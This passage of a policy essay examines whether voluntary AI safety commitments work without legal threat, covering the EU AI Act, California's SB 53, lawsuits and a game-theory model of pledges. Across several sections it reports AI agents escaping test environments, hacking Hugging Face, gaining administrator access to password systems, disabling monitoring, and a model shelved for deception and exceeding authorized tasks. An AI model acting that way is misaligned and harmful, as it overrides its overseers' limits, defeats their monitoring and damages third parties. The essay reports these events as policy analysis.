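Soon after these disclosures, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report on September 28, 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Rugaber and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the next day that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

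No regulator had ordered this, so it counts as voluntary restraint. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because few businesses want an assistant that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. It also lost little by waiting, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A model that customers liked and that endangered only other people would be a harder test of voluntary restraint.

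If the law had been the motive, OpenAI's standards would probably follow legal requirements, and it might have released the model in countries with weaker rules. Nothing in its public explanation suggests either. The timing is consistent with a political motive, since the news came out a day before the White House meeting, when the companies had good reason to show that they could police themselves. In that case, Lyon and Maxwell's model of forestalling would apply, with Congress and the public as the audience. The timing is equally consistent with the Hugging Face intrusion having made executives more cautious.

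Anthropic held back at an earlier stage of model development. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Smaller-scale research continued.

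Anthropic delayed training after dropping its promise to stop training regardless of competitors, so something other than a written pledge can evidently lead a company to slow down. The effect may be small, however. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is a fair measure of how much time the delay gives the rest of the world, but the stated aim was to make the next model safer, which the estimate does not measure.

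A company that mainly feared penalties would more naturally delay releasing a model than training one, because most harm to customers comes from models in use. Anthropic delayed both, so this doesn't settle its motive. The law could also have influenced the decision in a way that is missing from standard models of self-regulation. In those, firms act voluntarily to avoid regulation, whereas Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down. A company that wants rules for everyone can make its request more convincing by making a sacrifice first. If that was the motive, Anthropic should welcome a law that imposes similar delays on all developers, and should be reluctant to keep delaying alone for long. If it acted only out of concern about its own model, it should wait until the safety work is finished, whatever Congress and its rivals do.

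### What METR found at Anthropic

Outsiders can check the risk reports that Anthropic promised in its revised policy. In October 2026, METR reviewed the part of one report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

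Anthropic's low risk in July may be little evidence that its precautions will be enough for more capable models. Similarly, a factory running at half capacity may emit little even if its filters don't work, and its emissions may rise when business improves. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

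METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had come second in the study by Wang and colleagues, which scored companies on published documents. METR examined different practices almost two years later, but its review shows that even a company that discloses a great deal can look better in published documents than it does to a reviewer with access.

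Anthropic showed METR, an outside critic, unflattering examples, which a company that wanted only to satisfy a legal requirement would have had little reason to do. This is some evidence that Anthropic had another motive. It may have wanted advice, or hoped that customers and investors would trust a company that accepts criticism. But METR depended on Anthropic for access to the evidence. A government inspector with legal powers could demand such evidence, even from companies that would never have invited METR to see it.

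## What legal threats AI companies face

Several governments now have the legal power to demand evidence from AI companies. The European Union and California have binding laws on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models, but the United States still has no federal law on it.

The table lists the main legal risks that AI companies faced over safety in early December 2026. The last column is a judgment based on the evidence below.

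| Source of the threat | Who can investigate | Main sanction | Used so far? | How likely a penalty looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sales | Demands for information | Investigations likely, a large fine uncertain |
| California's frontier AI law | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No known suit | Possible, but small |
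| New York's RAISE Act | A state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet in force | Too early to tell |
| Consumer and nuisance law | State attorneys general | Court orders, loss of profits, penalties per violation | Several suits pending | Substantial |
| Computer crime law | Prosecutors and victims | Damages, court orders, prosecution | One civil suit pending | Uncertain |
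| A new federal law | A proposed regulator | Power to block a model | Does not exist | Low in the near future |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer. It can also fine a company just for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

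The Commission began to use these powers within about ten weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' intrusions into other organizations, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

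It is less clear whether the Commission can punish the intrusions. The act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the act defines those as tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and neither company meant to do that. Another obstacle is that the Hugging Face intrusion happened in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. If the exemption holds, the act will be weakest during testing before a model goes on the market, when the worst known accidents have happened.

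Companies can show that they meet the act's mandatory duties by signing its voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to keep a safety framework, report to the AI Office on each of its most powerful models, and use outside evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance in some other way, and the Commission can take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. The EPA's Audit Policy similarly offered volunteers better treatment under penalties that applied to everyone.

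### How large a fine would have to be

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the 3 percent cap is €1.2 billion. The €15 million figure matters only if turnover is below €500 million. Suppose the developer could save €230 million by skipping safety work that the act requires. If it cares only about money, the fine deters it only when the chance that the Commission will detect the breach and impose the full fine exceeds about 19 percent (€230 million divided by €1.2 billion).

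Smaller or later fines require a higher chance. The table discounts future costs by 10 percent a year.

| Expected fine | Value today | Chance needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum, paid at once | €1.2 billion | 19% |
| The maximum, paid in five years | €745 million | 31% |
| Half the maximum, paid at once | €600 million | 38% |
| A tenth of the maximum, paid at once | €120 million | Even certainty is not enough |

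The act requires fines to be proportionate, so a first offender might not expect one near the maximum. Long appeals would weaken the threat further.

Restricting sales could hurt more than a fine. If the same developer earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, a six-week suspension would cost it about €1.15 billion in revenue, though less in profit. But a suspension would also hurt European businesses that depend on the model, so the Commission might hesitate to impose one. A moderate fine may therefore be the more credible threat.

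### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A promise like the one companies made in Seoul therefore becomes legally binding in California once a developer includes it in its framework.

This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation, except that no official has to approve the company's rules. A company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or making its promises vaguer. It can also change its framework later if it publishes any material change and a reason within 30 days, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology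 changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing technical limits into a statute, but it doesn't explain why a regulator shouldn't be able to reject a weak framework.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a developer risks up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or report an incident, or makes a statement the law forbids. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. Only the attorney general can sue.

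A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how the law could work. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework saying it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such tiers in the documents for three later releases and accused the company of at least three violations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had evaluated the models under a separate framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control.

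Anyone can check this accusation by reading the documents, which was seldom possible with the White House commitments. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier did. OpenAI could probably publish the missing tiers for less than that, so cost is probably not why it hasn't done so. The attorney general does not appear to have sued anyone under the law.

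SB 53 also has a high threshold for reporting safety incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. California said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Loss of control counts only if it causes serious harm. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls counts only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025), the text of the law published by ETO AGORA, defines that risk as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

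Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State legislators then moved away from liability and toward transparency, partly because of the controversy over that bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). After the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI may have changed its mind, or it may have preferred to help write a change that now looked likely.

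The law makes violations more likely to be detected. It protects employees who report serious dangers and requires companies to tell safety staff about their rights. From January 2027, the state must publish annual summaries of critical safety incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An employee who sees managers ignore a security warning would have somewhere to report it, but this helps only if the neglect breaks the law or creates a danger the law covers.

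New York passed its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in late 2025. It takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that adds further requirements, according to KPMG (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their users are. If so, the three states could largely set national policy without Congress.

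### Suits over the Hugging Face intrusion

Older laws gave California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, stronger enforcement tools. He announced a formal investigation of the intrusion in August 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and sued on November 16. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Office of the Attorney General said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

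California's complaint against OpenAI accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its testing. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the complaint alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. It also alleges that, in another case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation.

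The total penalty depends far more on how many violations a court counts than on the amount of each penalty. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Eighty violations at $2,500 each would cost only $200,000. But if a court counted a misleading statement separately for each of a million users, the total would be $2.5 billion. Courts have accepted high counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

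The suit also means that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. A company that advertises its precautions and neglects them may have deceived its customers. The risk of a suit could deter companies from making promises only for show, but it could equally lead their lawyers to remove specific promises from public documents.

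Some of the evidence in the complaint came from OpenAI. Besides the figure of 80 incidents, Bonta cites the company's own reports that its internal agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models were harder to supervise. Colorado similarly sought fines from Coors for emissions that the brewer had discovered in its own audit. California does not reduce penalties for AI companies that report their own failures, so a company may conclude that investigating or publishing less is safer, unless a victim is likely to disclose the failure anyway.

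OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. If the case ends in a court order limited to OpenAI, its competitors will face only the threat of similar suits.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on September 29. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that the group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. The complaint relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly entering someone else's system without permission. OpenAI might answer that its agents acted without its knowledge, but Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a California law, in force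 since January, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of its case, and the court may first have to decide whether a group that was not hacked can sue. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

In other suits, at least eight states accuse OpenAI of endangering children and deceiving adults with its chatbot. British Columbia has sued the company for allegedly failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). These cases show that governments are willing to sue AI companies, though winning them would not establish how carefully a company must test an unreleased model.

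In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball notes. The warning shows that Anthropic considered legal claims a risk worth disclosing. It doesn't prove that managers changed their decisions, because companies routinely list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits.

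Federal consumer law could in principle reach the whole industry, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive promises. Duball points out that Trump left that agency out when he listed the bodies that would deal with misuse of AI. According to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks argued that existing laws would punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but this argument fails for a disaster too large for the company ever to pay for, and insurers would be reluctant to cover one.

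### Federal bills and federal pre-emption

On September 29, 2026, while the AI companies' leaders were at the White House to sign the Joint Commitment, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety reviews. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they threatened national security. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill.

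Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, so the defeat shows little about how a vote would have gone. Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that a federal standard should also address the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. He was working on a different bill with two colleagues, one from each party. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, favored mandatory testing before release, and he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had been pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that negotiators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

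By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

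None of the three is law, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January would have to start over. Trump opposes federal legislation and could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. When asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." House Speaker Mike Johnson promised only further deliberation. The direct threat from Congress is therefore weak for a company deciding how carefully to test a model this winter.

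A serious accident could change that quickly. Senator Brian Schatz said that if AI caused a catastrophe before the election, senators should return to Washington to deal with it. The chance of a law therefore depends partly on what the companies do. But a law provoked by one developer would also bind its competitors, which creates the usual free-rider problem.

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could remove much of the existing pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force. CSIS's *Toward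 a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

Whether federal pre-emption weakens the threat to companies depends on what replaces the state laws. In September 2026 Senate negotiators had a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, but it would also have imposed a duty of care on developers and let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Removing the risk of a $1 million fine in California would matter little to a company if the government could block its next model, but overriding state laws would matter a great deal if nothing replaced them. The three proposals from December leave stronger state laws in place, which preserves the existing pressure on companies but may cost the proposals Republican votes.

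### How the threat has changed since 2023

Governments' legal power, their ability to detect breaches and their political will have not moved together.

| | Legal power | Ability to detect a breach | Political will |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | No law aimed at frontier models; EU act under negotiation | Mostly companies' own statements | Rising in Washington and Brussels |
| Early 2025 | EU act passed, but its duties for these models not yet in force; Biden's order rescinded | Little better | Falling in Washington |
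| December 2026 | EU and California laws in force, New York's about to be | Formal requests, subpoenas, protected employees and victims | Strong in some states, active in the EU, divided in Congress, opposed by the president |

In 2023 AI companies had to guess what future laws would require. The legal threat in the United States was weakest in early 2025, though developers with European customers already knew that binding duties were coming. In late 2026 companies face investigations, and the main uncertainty is how far existing laws reach and how severely governments will enforce them.

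Legal pressure is also stronger for some promises than for others. A company that fails to publish a safety framework now risks a penalty in California, and one that publishes false claims also risks suits under consumer law. But no law in force clearly requires a developer to stop training a model because its safety measures are behind schedule. The promise to stop in that situation was the most demanding one that companies made in Seoul, and Anthropic later weakened it. The EU act comes closest to such a requirement, because it requires developers to reduce serious risks and lets the Commission restrict a model's sale, but its research exemption may cover a model kept inside the company.

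### When the government penalizes restraint

One American sanction that has taken effect discourages self-regulation. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a company's products from defense work.

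On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

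The case concerns what military customers may do with a model. It does not penalize Anthropic for testing its models carefully or publishing a safety framework, and the government is entitled to choose its suppliers. But a company that depends on government contracts could reasonably conclude that some limits on use are expensive. Suppose it expects a limit on military use to save it $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers, but also expects a 10 percent chance that the government will cancel contracts worth $1 billion in profit in response. The expected loss is $100 million, twice the expected savings, so a company that cares only about money will drop the limit.

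Anthropic fought the designation in court instead. Fear of regulation can hardly explain that choice, because the government was threatening the company for asking for limits. The dispute is therefore evidence against the claim that firms restrain themselves only under a credible government threat. Anthropic may still have had commercial reasons, since a reputation for keeping to its principles could help it recruit researchers and win customers who distrust its rivals.

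## Whether the evidence carries over to AI commitments

The case for doubting AI companies' promises rests on three premises:

1. In the industries that researchers have studied, promises improved conduct mainly where inspection or a likely law stood behind them.
2. Most AI commitments have little of either behind them.
3. AI development resembles those industries in the respects that matter.

If all three premises are true, AI commitments will probably change little on their own. The conclusion isn't certain, because the word "mainly" in the first premise allows exceptions, and some AI commitments might be among them.

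### Did earlier promises depend on a threat?

The carmakers' early progress on automatic brakes and the fall in accidents under Responsible Care count against the first premise. A broader objection is that nearly every firm in these studies already faced penalties under existing law, so researchers can't be confident that promises fail when there is no threat of penalties.

In both exceptions, however, companies had reasons of their own to improve. The first premise still holds if limited to promises that cost a company more than it gains by keeping them. The shortage of cases without any threat is a weaker objection to this premise than to the strong claim, because comparisons between firms under more and less pressure also support the premise. Nobody has documented an industry keeping a costly promise to benefit strangers without any threat.

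### A threat that companies cannot predict

Some AI promises already have legal force in Europe and California. American companies also have reason to fear the federal government, even though it has no law on frontier AI. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI agreed "voluntarily" only after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and that the controls are an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that some executives at frontier AI companies considered the Trump administration's approach more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

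That is strong evidence of a threat, but a threat gives a company a reason to keep its promises only if keeping them makes the penalty less likely. Suppose a company expects a federal intervention to cost it $500 million. If it puts the chance of intervention at 20 percent whether or not it keeps its safety promises, keeping them saves it nothing. If keeping them would reduce the chance to 5 percent, it should be willing to spend up to $75 million on them.

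The Trump administration has made it hard for AI companies to see a connection between restraining themselves and avoiding government action. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes case-by-case interventions with few published standards, which leave companies guessing what officials want. The government also penalized Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use, so a company can't assume that more caution will protect it from penalties.

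Federal review of new models is a partial exception. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Clark (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Tests Big Tech’s Appetite for Oversight*, reports that some AI leaders feared this voluntary review could turn into stricter controls on releases. A developer with that fear has a good reason to cooperate, much as an industry regulates itself to avert a law.

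But the review covers only part of what companies have promised. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that determine which models to submit. They reportedly wanted to review models nearly ready for launch, so they would learn little about earlier internal tests, such as those in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They also seem to have left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

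The second premise is therefore too strong. AI companies face a good deal of government pressure, but for most of their safety commitments, little of that pressure depends on whether the companies keep them.

### How AI development differs from earlier industries

Differences that make voluntary action harder in AI make the companies' promises more likely to fail. The third premise is doubtful only if AI has advantages that the earlier industries lacked.

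The small number of leading AI developers may be an advantage. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment, whereas King and Lenox counted about 1,500 firms with chemical plants. If six AI companies had to share the cost of a disaster, as nuclear operators do, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss would cost each company about $1.7 million on average, which would pay for some inspections.

No law makes AI developers share such costs. A disaster at one could still lead to strict rules for all, so they have some interest in one another's conduct. But nuclear operators send inspectors into one another's plants, while the signatories of the Joint Commitment have promised only to meet and agree on standards. The commitment also doesn't bind Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign developer.

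AI companies also gain from some of their safety work, as OpenAI may have done by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. But customers have much less reason to care whether a company tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, or how securely it runs experiments on unreleased models.

Skilled researchers can quit a company they consider reckless, and a competitor will probably hire them. Inflection's loss of most of its staff to Microsoft shows how much damage departures can do. But OpenAI's staff warned about security months before the Hugging Face intrusion, and executives went ahead anyway. If the most worried employees leave, those who remain may also be less likely to object. Staff may therefore do more good by reporting problems to someone with power over the company than by threatening to leave.

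Other differences make voluntary action harder. Outsiders can't easily see how carefully a company tests a model, and AI has no counterpart to the Toxics Release Inventory. Economists disagreed about the 33/50 program even though they had public figures for each plant's releases. Counting AI incidents is a poor substitute, because a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents.

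Competition also gives AI developers more to lose by being cautious. A chemical company that installs better filters may earn less that year but can keep its customers, while an AI developer that delays a model by six months may lose customers, researchers and investors to the company that takes the lead. Fining a polluter can also improve its behavior the next year, but the worst harms from AI might come before any penalty, and a later fine can't undo a catastrophe.

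These differences matter more for some promises than for others. The last column of the table lists the earlier case that each promise most resembles, though these matches are a matter of judgment.

| Promise | Can outsiders check it? | Does the company gain by keeping it? | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe what a model can do | Yes | Yes, it advertises the model | Automatic brakes |
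| Stop a model from deceiving its users | Partly, by using it | Yes, customers want this | Accidents under Responsible Care |
| Protect model weights from theft | Hardly | Yes, though others would also suffer from a theft | Accidents under Responsible Care |
| Test for dangers to the public | Only with inside access | A little | Pollution under Responsible Care |
| Stop training if safeguards fall behind | Only with inside access | No, if rivals continue | European carmakers' carbon dioxide target |

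The argument is persuasive for the last two promises but much less so for the first three. Companies would probably do a fair amount to stop their models from deceiving customers even if no government took an interest.

The comparison is also weak because most of the studies measured harms that occur all the time, such as toxic releases. The most serious harms from AI are rare or have never happened, so a company could neglect the risk for years without any visible result. The nuclear industry is the closest match in this respect, but a strong regulator backed its self-policing.

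### A model of safety pledges in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models AI development as a race between two developers for a large prize, such as dominance of a market. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which take time and money, or ignores them and moves faster. A developer that ignores them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

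In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000. A careful developer needs 100 rounds to reach it, and a careless one moves 1.5 times as fast. Each round, the developers also share 4 from selling their current products, and a careful developer pays 1 for its precautions. Two careful developers who finish together therefore earn 51 each per round: 50 from the prize and 2 from sales, minus 1 for precautions. The table shows rounded results for the same payoffs at three levels of risk.

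| Chance that carelessness ends in disaster | Both careful | Both careless | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 each | 62 each | 122 for the careless, 1 for the careful |
| 60% | 51 each | 31 each | 61 for the careless, 1 for the careful |
| 90% | 51 each | 8 each | 15 for the careless, 1 for the careful |

When the risk is 60 percent, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but each does better by being careless, whatever the other does. With these numbers, this happens when the risk is between about 33 and 78 percent. Developers tend to be careful without any rules when the risk is higher, and when it is lower, both do better if both are careless, because reaching the prize sooner is worth the risk of losing it.

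Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whichever strategy earns the most and occasionally try another at random. They calculate which strategies a population of 100 developers would use most of the time. If a regulator or a rival punishes every careless developer, safety improves where the risk is 60 percent. But many developers also become careful where the risk is 20 percent, although they would jointly earn more by taking the risk, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only where the risk is high, but early in a technology's development nobody knows the risk.

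Their solution is to let each pair of developers decide whether to pledge to be careful. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that breaks it is punished. Where the risk is low, most developers decline to pledge and accept the risk. Where it is 60 percent, the most successful strategy is to pledge, to be careful only with a partner that has also pledged, and to punish a partner that breaks the pledge. A developer that refuses to pledge then faces a careless rival rather than a careful one it could exploit, and earns 31. Two developers that keep their pledge earn 51 each, less any cost of making it.

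Developers in this model choose whether to pledge, but those who break a pledge are punished. Without a sanction, a developer that pledged and then cheated a careful partner would earn 61 instead of 51. In the main example, punishment lowers a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, below the careful developer's speed of 1. If the partner has to do the punishing, it slows down too. Losing 0.3 leaves it at 0.7, still faster than the cheater, but losing 1 stops it completely. Han and colleagues find that cheaters can survive when punishing them slows the partner this much. An outside institution can punish without slowing the honest developer, though a sanction half as large gives weaker results.

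This argument supports punishing broken promises, but gives little reason to rely on promises that nobody enforces. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted half of the successful strategy by saying that their precautions may depend on what competitors do. The Joint Commitment lacks the other half, a sanction on companies that break their word.

The favorable result depends on several assumptions that are doubtful for AI. The first is that everyone notices when a developer breaks its pledge. Suppose instead that an institution detects only some breaches, but early enough for the cheater to lose the race. With the payoffs above and a 60 percent risk of disaster, a developer no longer gains by cheating once the chance of detection exceeds about 16 percent. If the risk is 40 percent, cheating is more tempting, and the chance of detection must exceed about 45 percent. Moderate inspection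 could therefore be enough, but published documents alone may not provide it.

The model also leaves out everyone except the developers. A disaster destroys the careless developer's earnings and harms nobody else, so "over-regulation" means only that the developers earn less than they could. If a disaster also harmed the public, carelessness in the 20 percent row would become worse for society as a whole once the harm to outsiders from each disaster exceeded about 70 percent of the prize's value. For a technology that could kill many people, the range in which carelessness is desirable may be very small.

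Developers in the model can't choose what to promise, either. The pledge is to take every precaution in every round, whereas AI companies write their own pledges. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later overview of this research, acknowledges that the work treats conduct as either safe or unsafe, with nothing in between. Han and colleagues also leave pledges among more than two developers for future work. Finally, they assume that precautions only add expense and delay. If safety work attracts customers, developers will be careful more often than the model predicts.

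### Positions on the Joint Commitment

Trump defends the Joint Commitment by arguing that the companies can police themselves and that outsiders would struggle to police them. Duball quotes him as saying that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He also compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). Rugaber and colleagues add that he planned to name a committee of about 10 people to oversee the effort. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

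The complexity of AI models makes work hard for inspectors, but equally hard for the outside auditors on whom the accord relies. It is a reason to give the inspectors technical training and plenty of access, but it doesn't show that the companies will inspect themselves honestly.

The executives who signed made different arguments. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If that were always true, companies would take every worthwhile precaution out of self-interest, and neither laws nor promises would matter much. The reports that OpenAI's executives hurried its testing despite staff warnings suggest that speed and safety sometimes conflict. Some signatories didn't present the accord as a complete answer. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended it as a start, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the risks were "very real" and that how to address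 them was still under discussion.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that the pact is insufficient because companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had made the point more generally in *The empty national AI policy framework*, where he wrote that "power does not regulate itself". Responsible Care supports his objection, because the chemical industry wrote the terms of that program itself and left out any limit on emissions.

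Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favorable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, although it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. A common standard could be valuable, since voluntary programs with more rigorous rules have tended to do better. But one written by the companies could be as easy to meet as the carmakers' low-speed braking test.

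Wheeler and Londoño could both be right, because a step can be positive but not enough. The companies' next actions will be more informative than the text they signed. Their minimum standards are due by the end of January 2027. Londoño's optimism will look justified if those standards are specific enough for an auditor to fail a company and the public learns when that happens, but Wheeler's criticism will be hard to answer if each company can decide what its auditor examines.

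Others want the government to enforce the accord. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues it will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Duball also cites Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. His position is close to the strong claim, and it goes too far for promises that companies profit from keeping.

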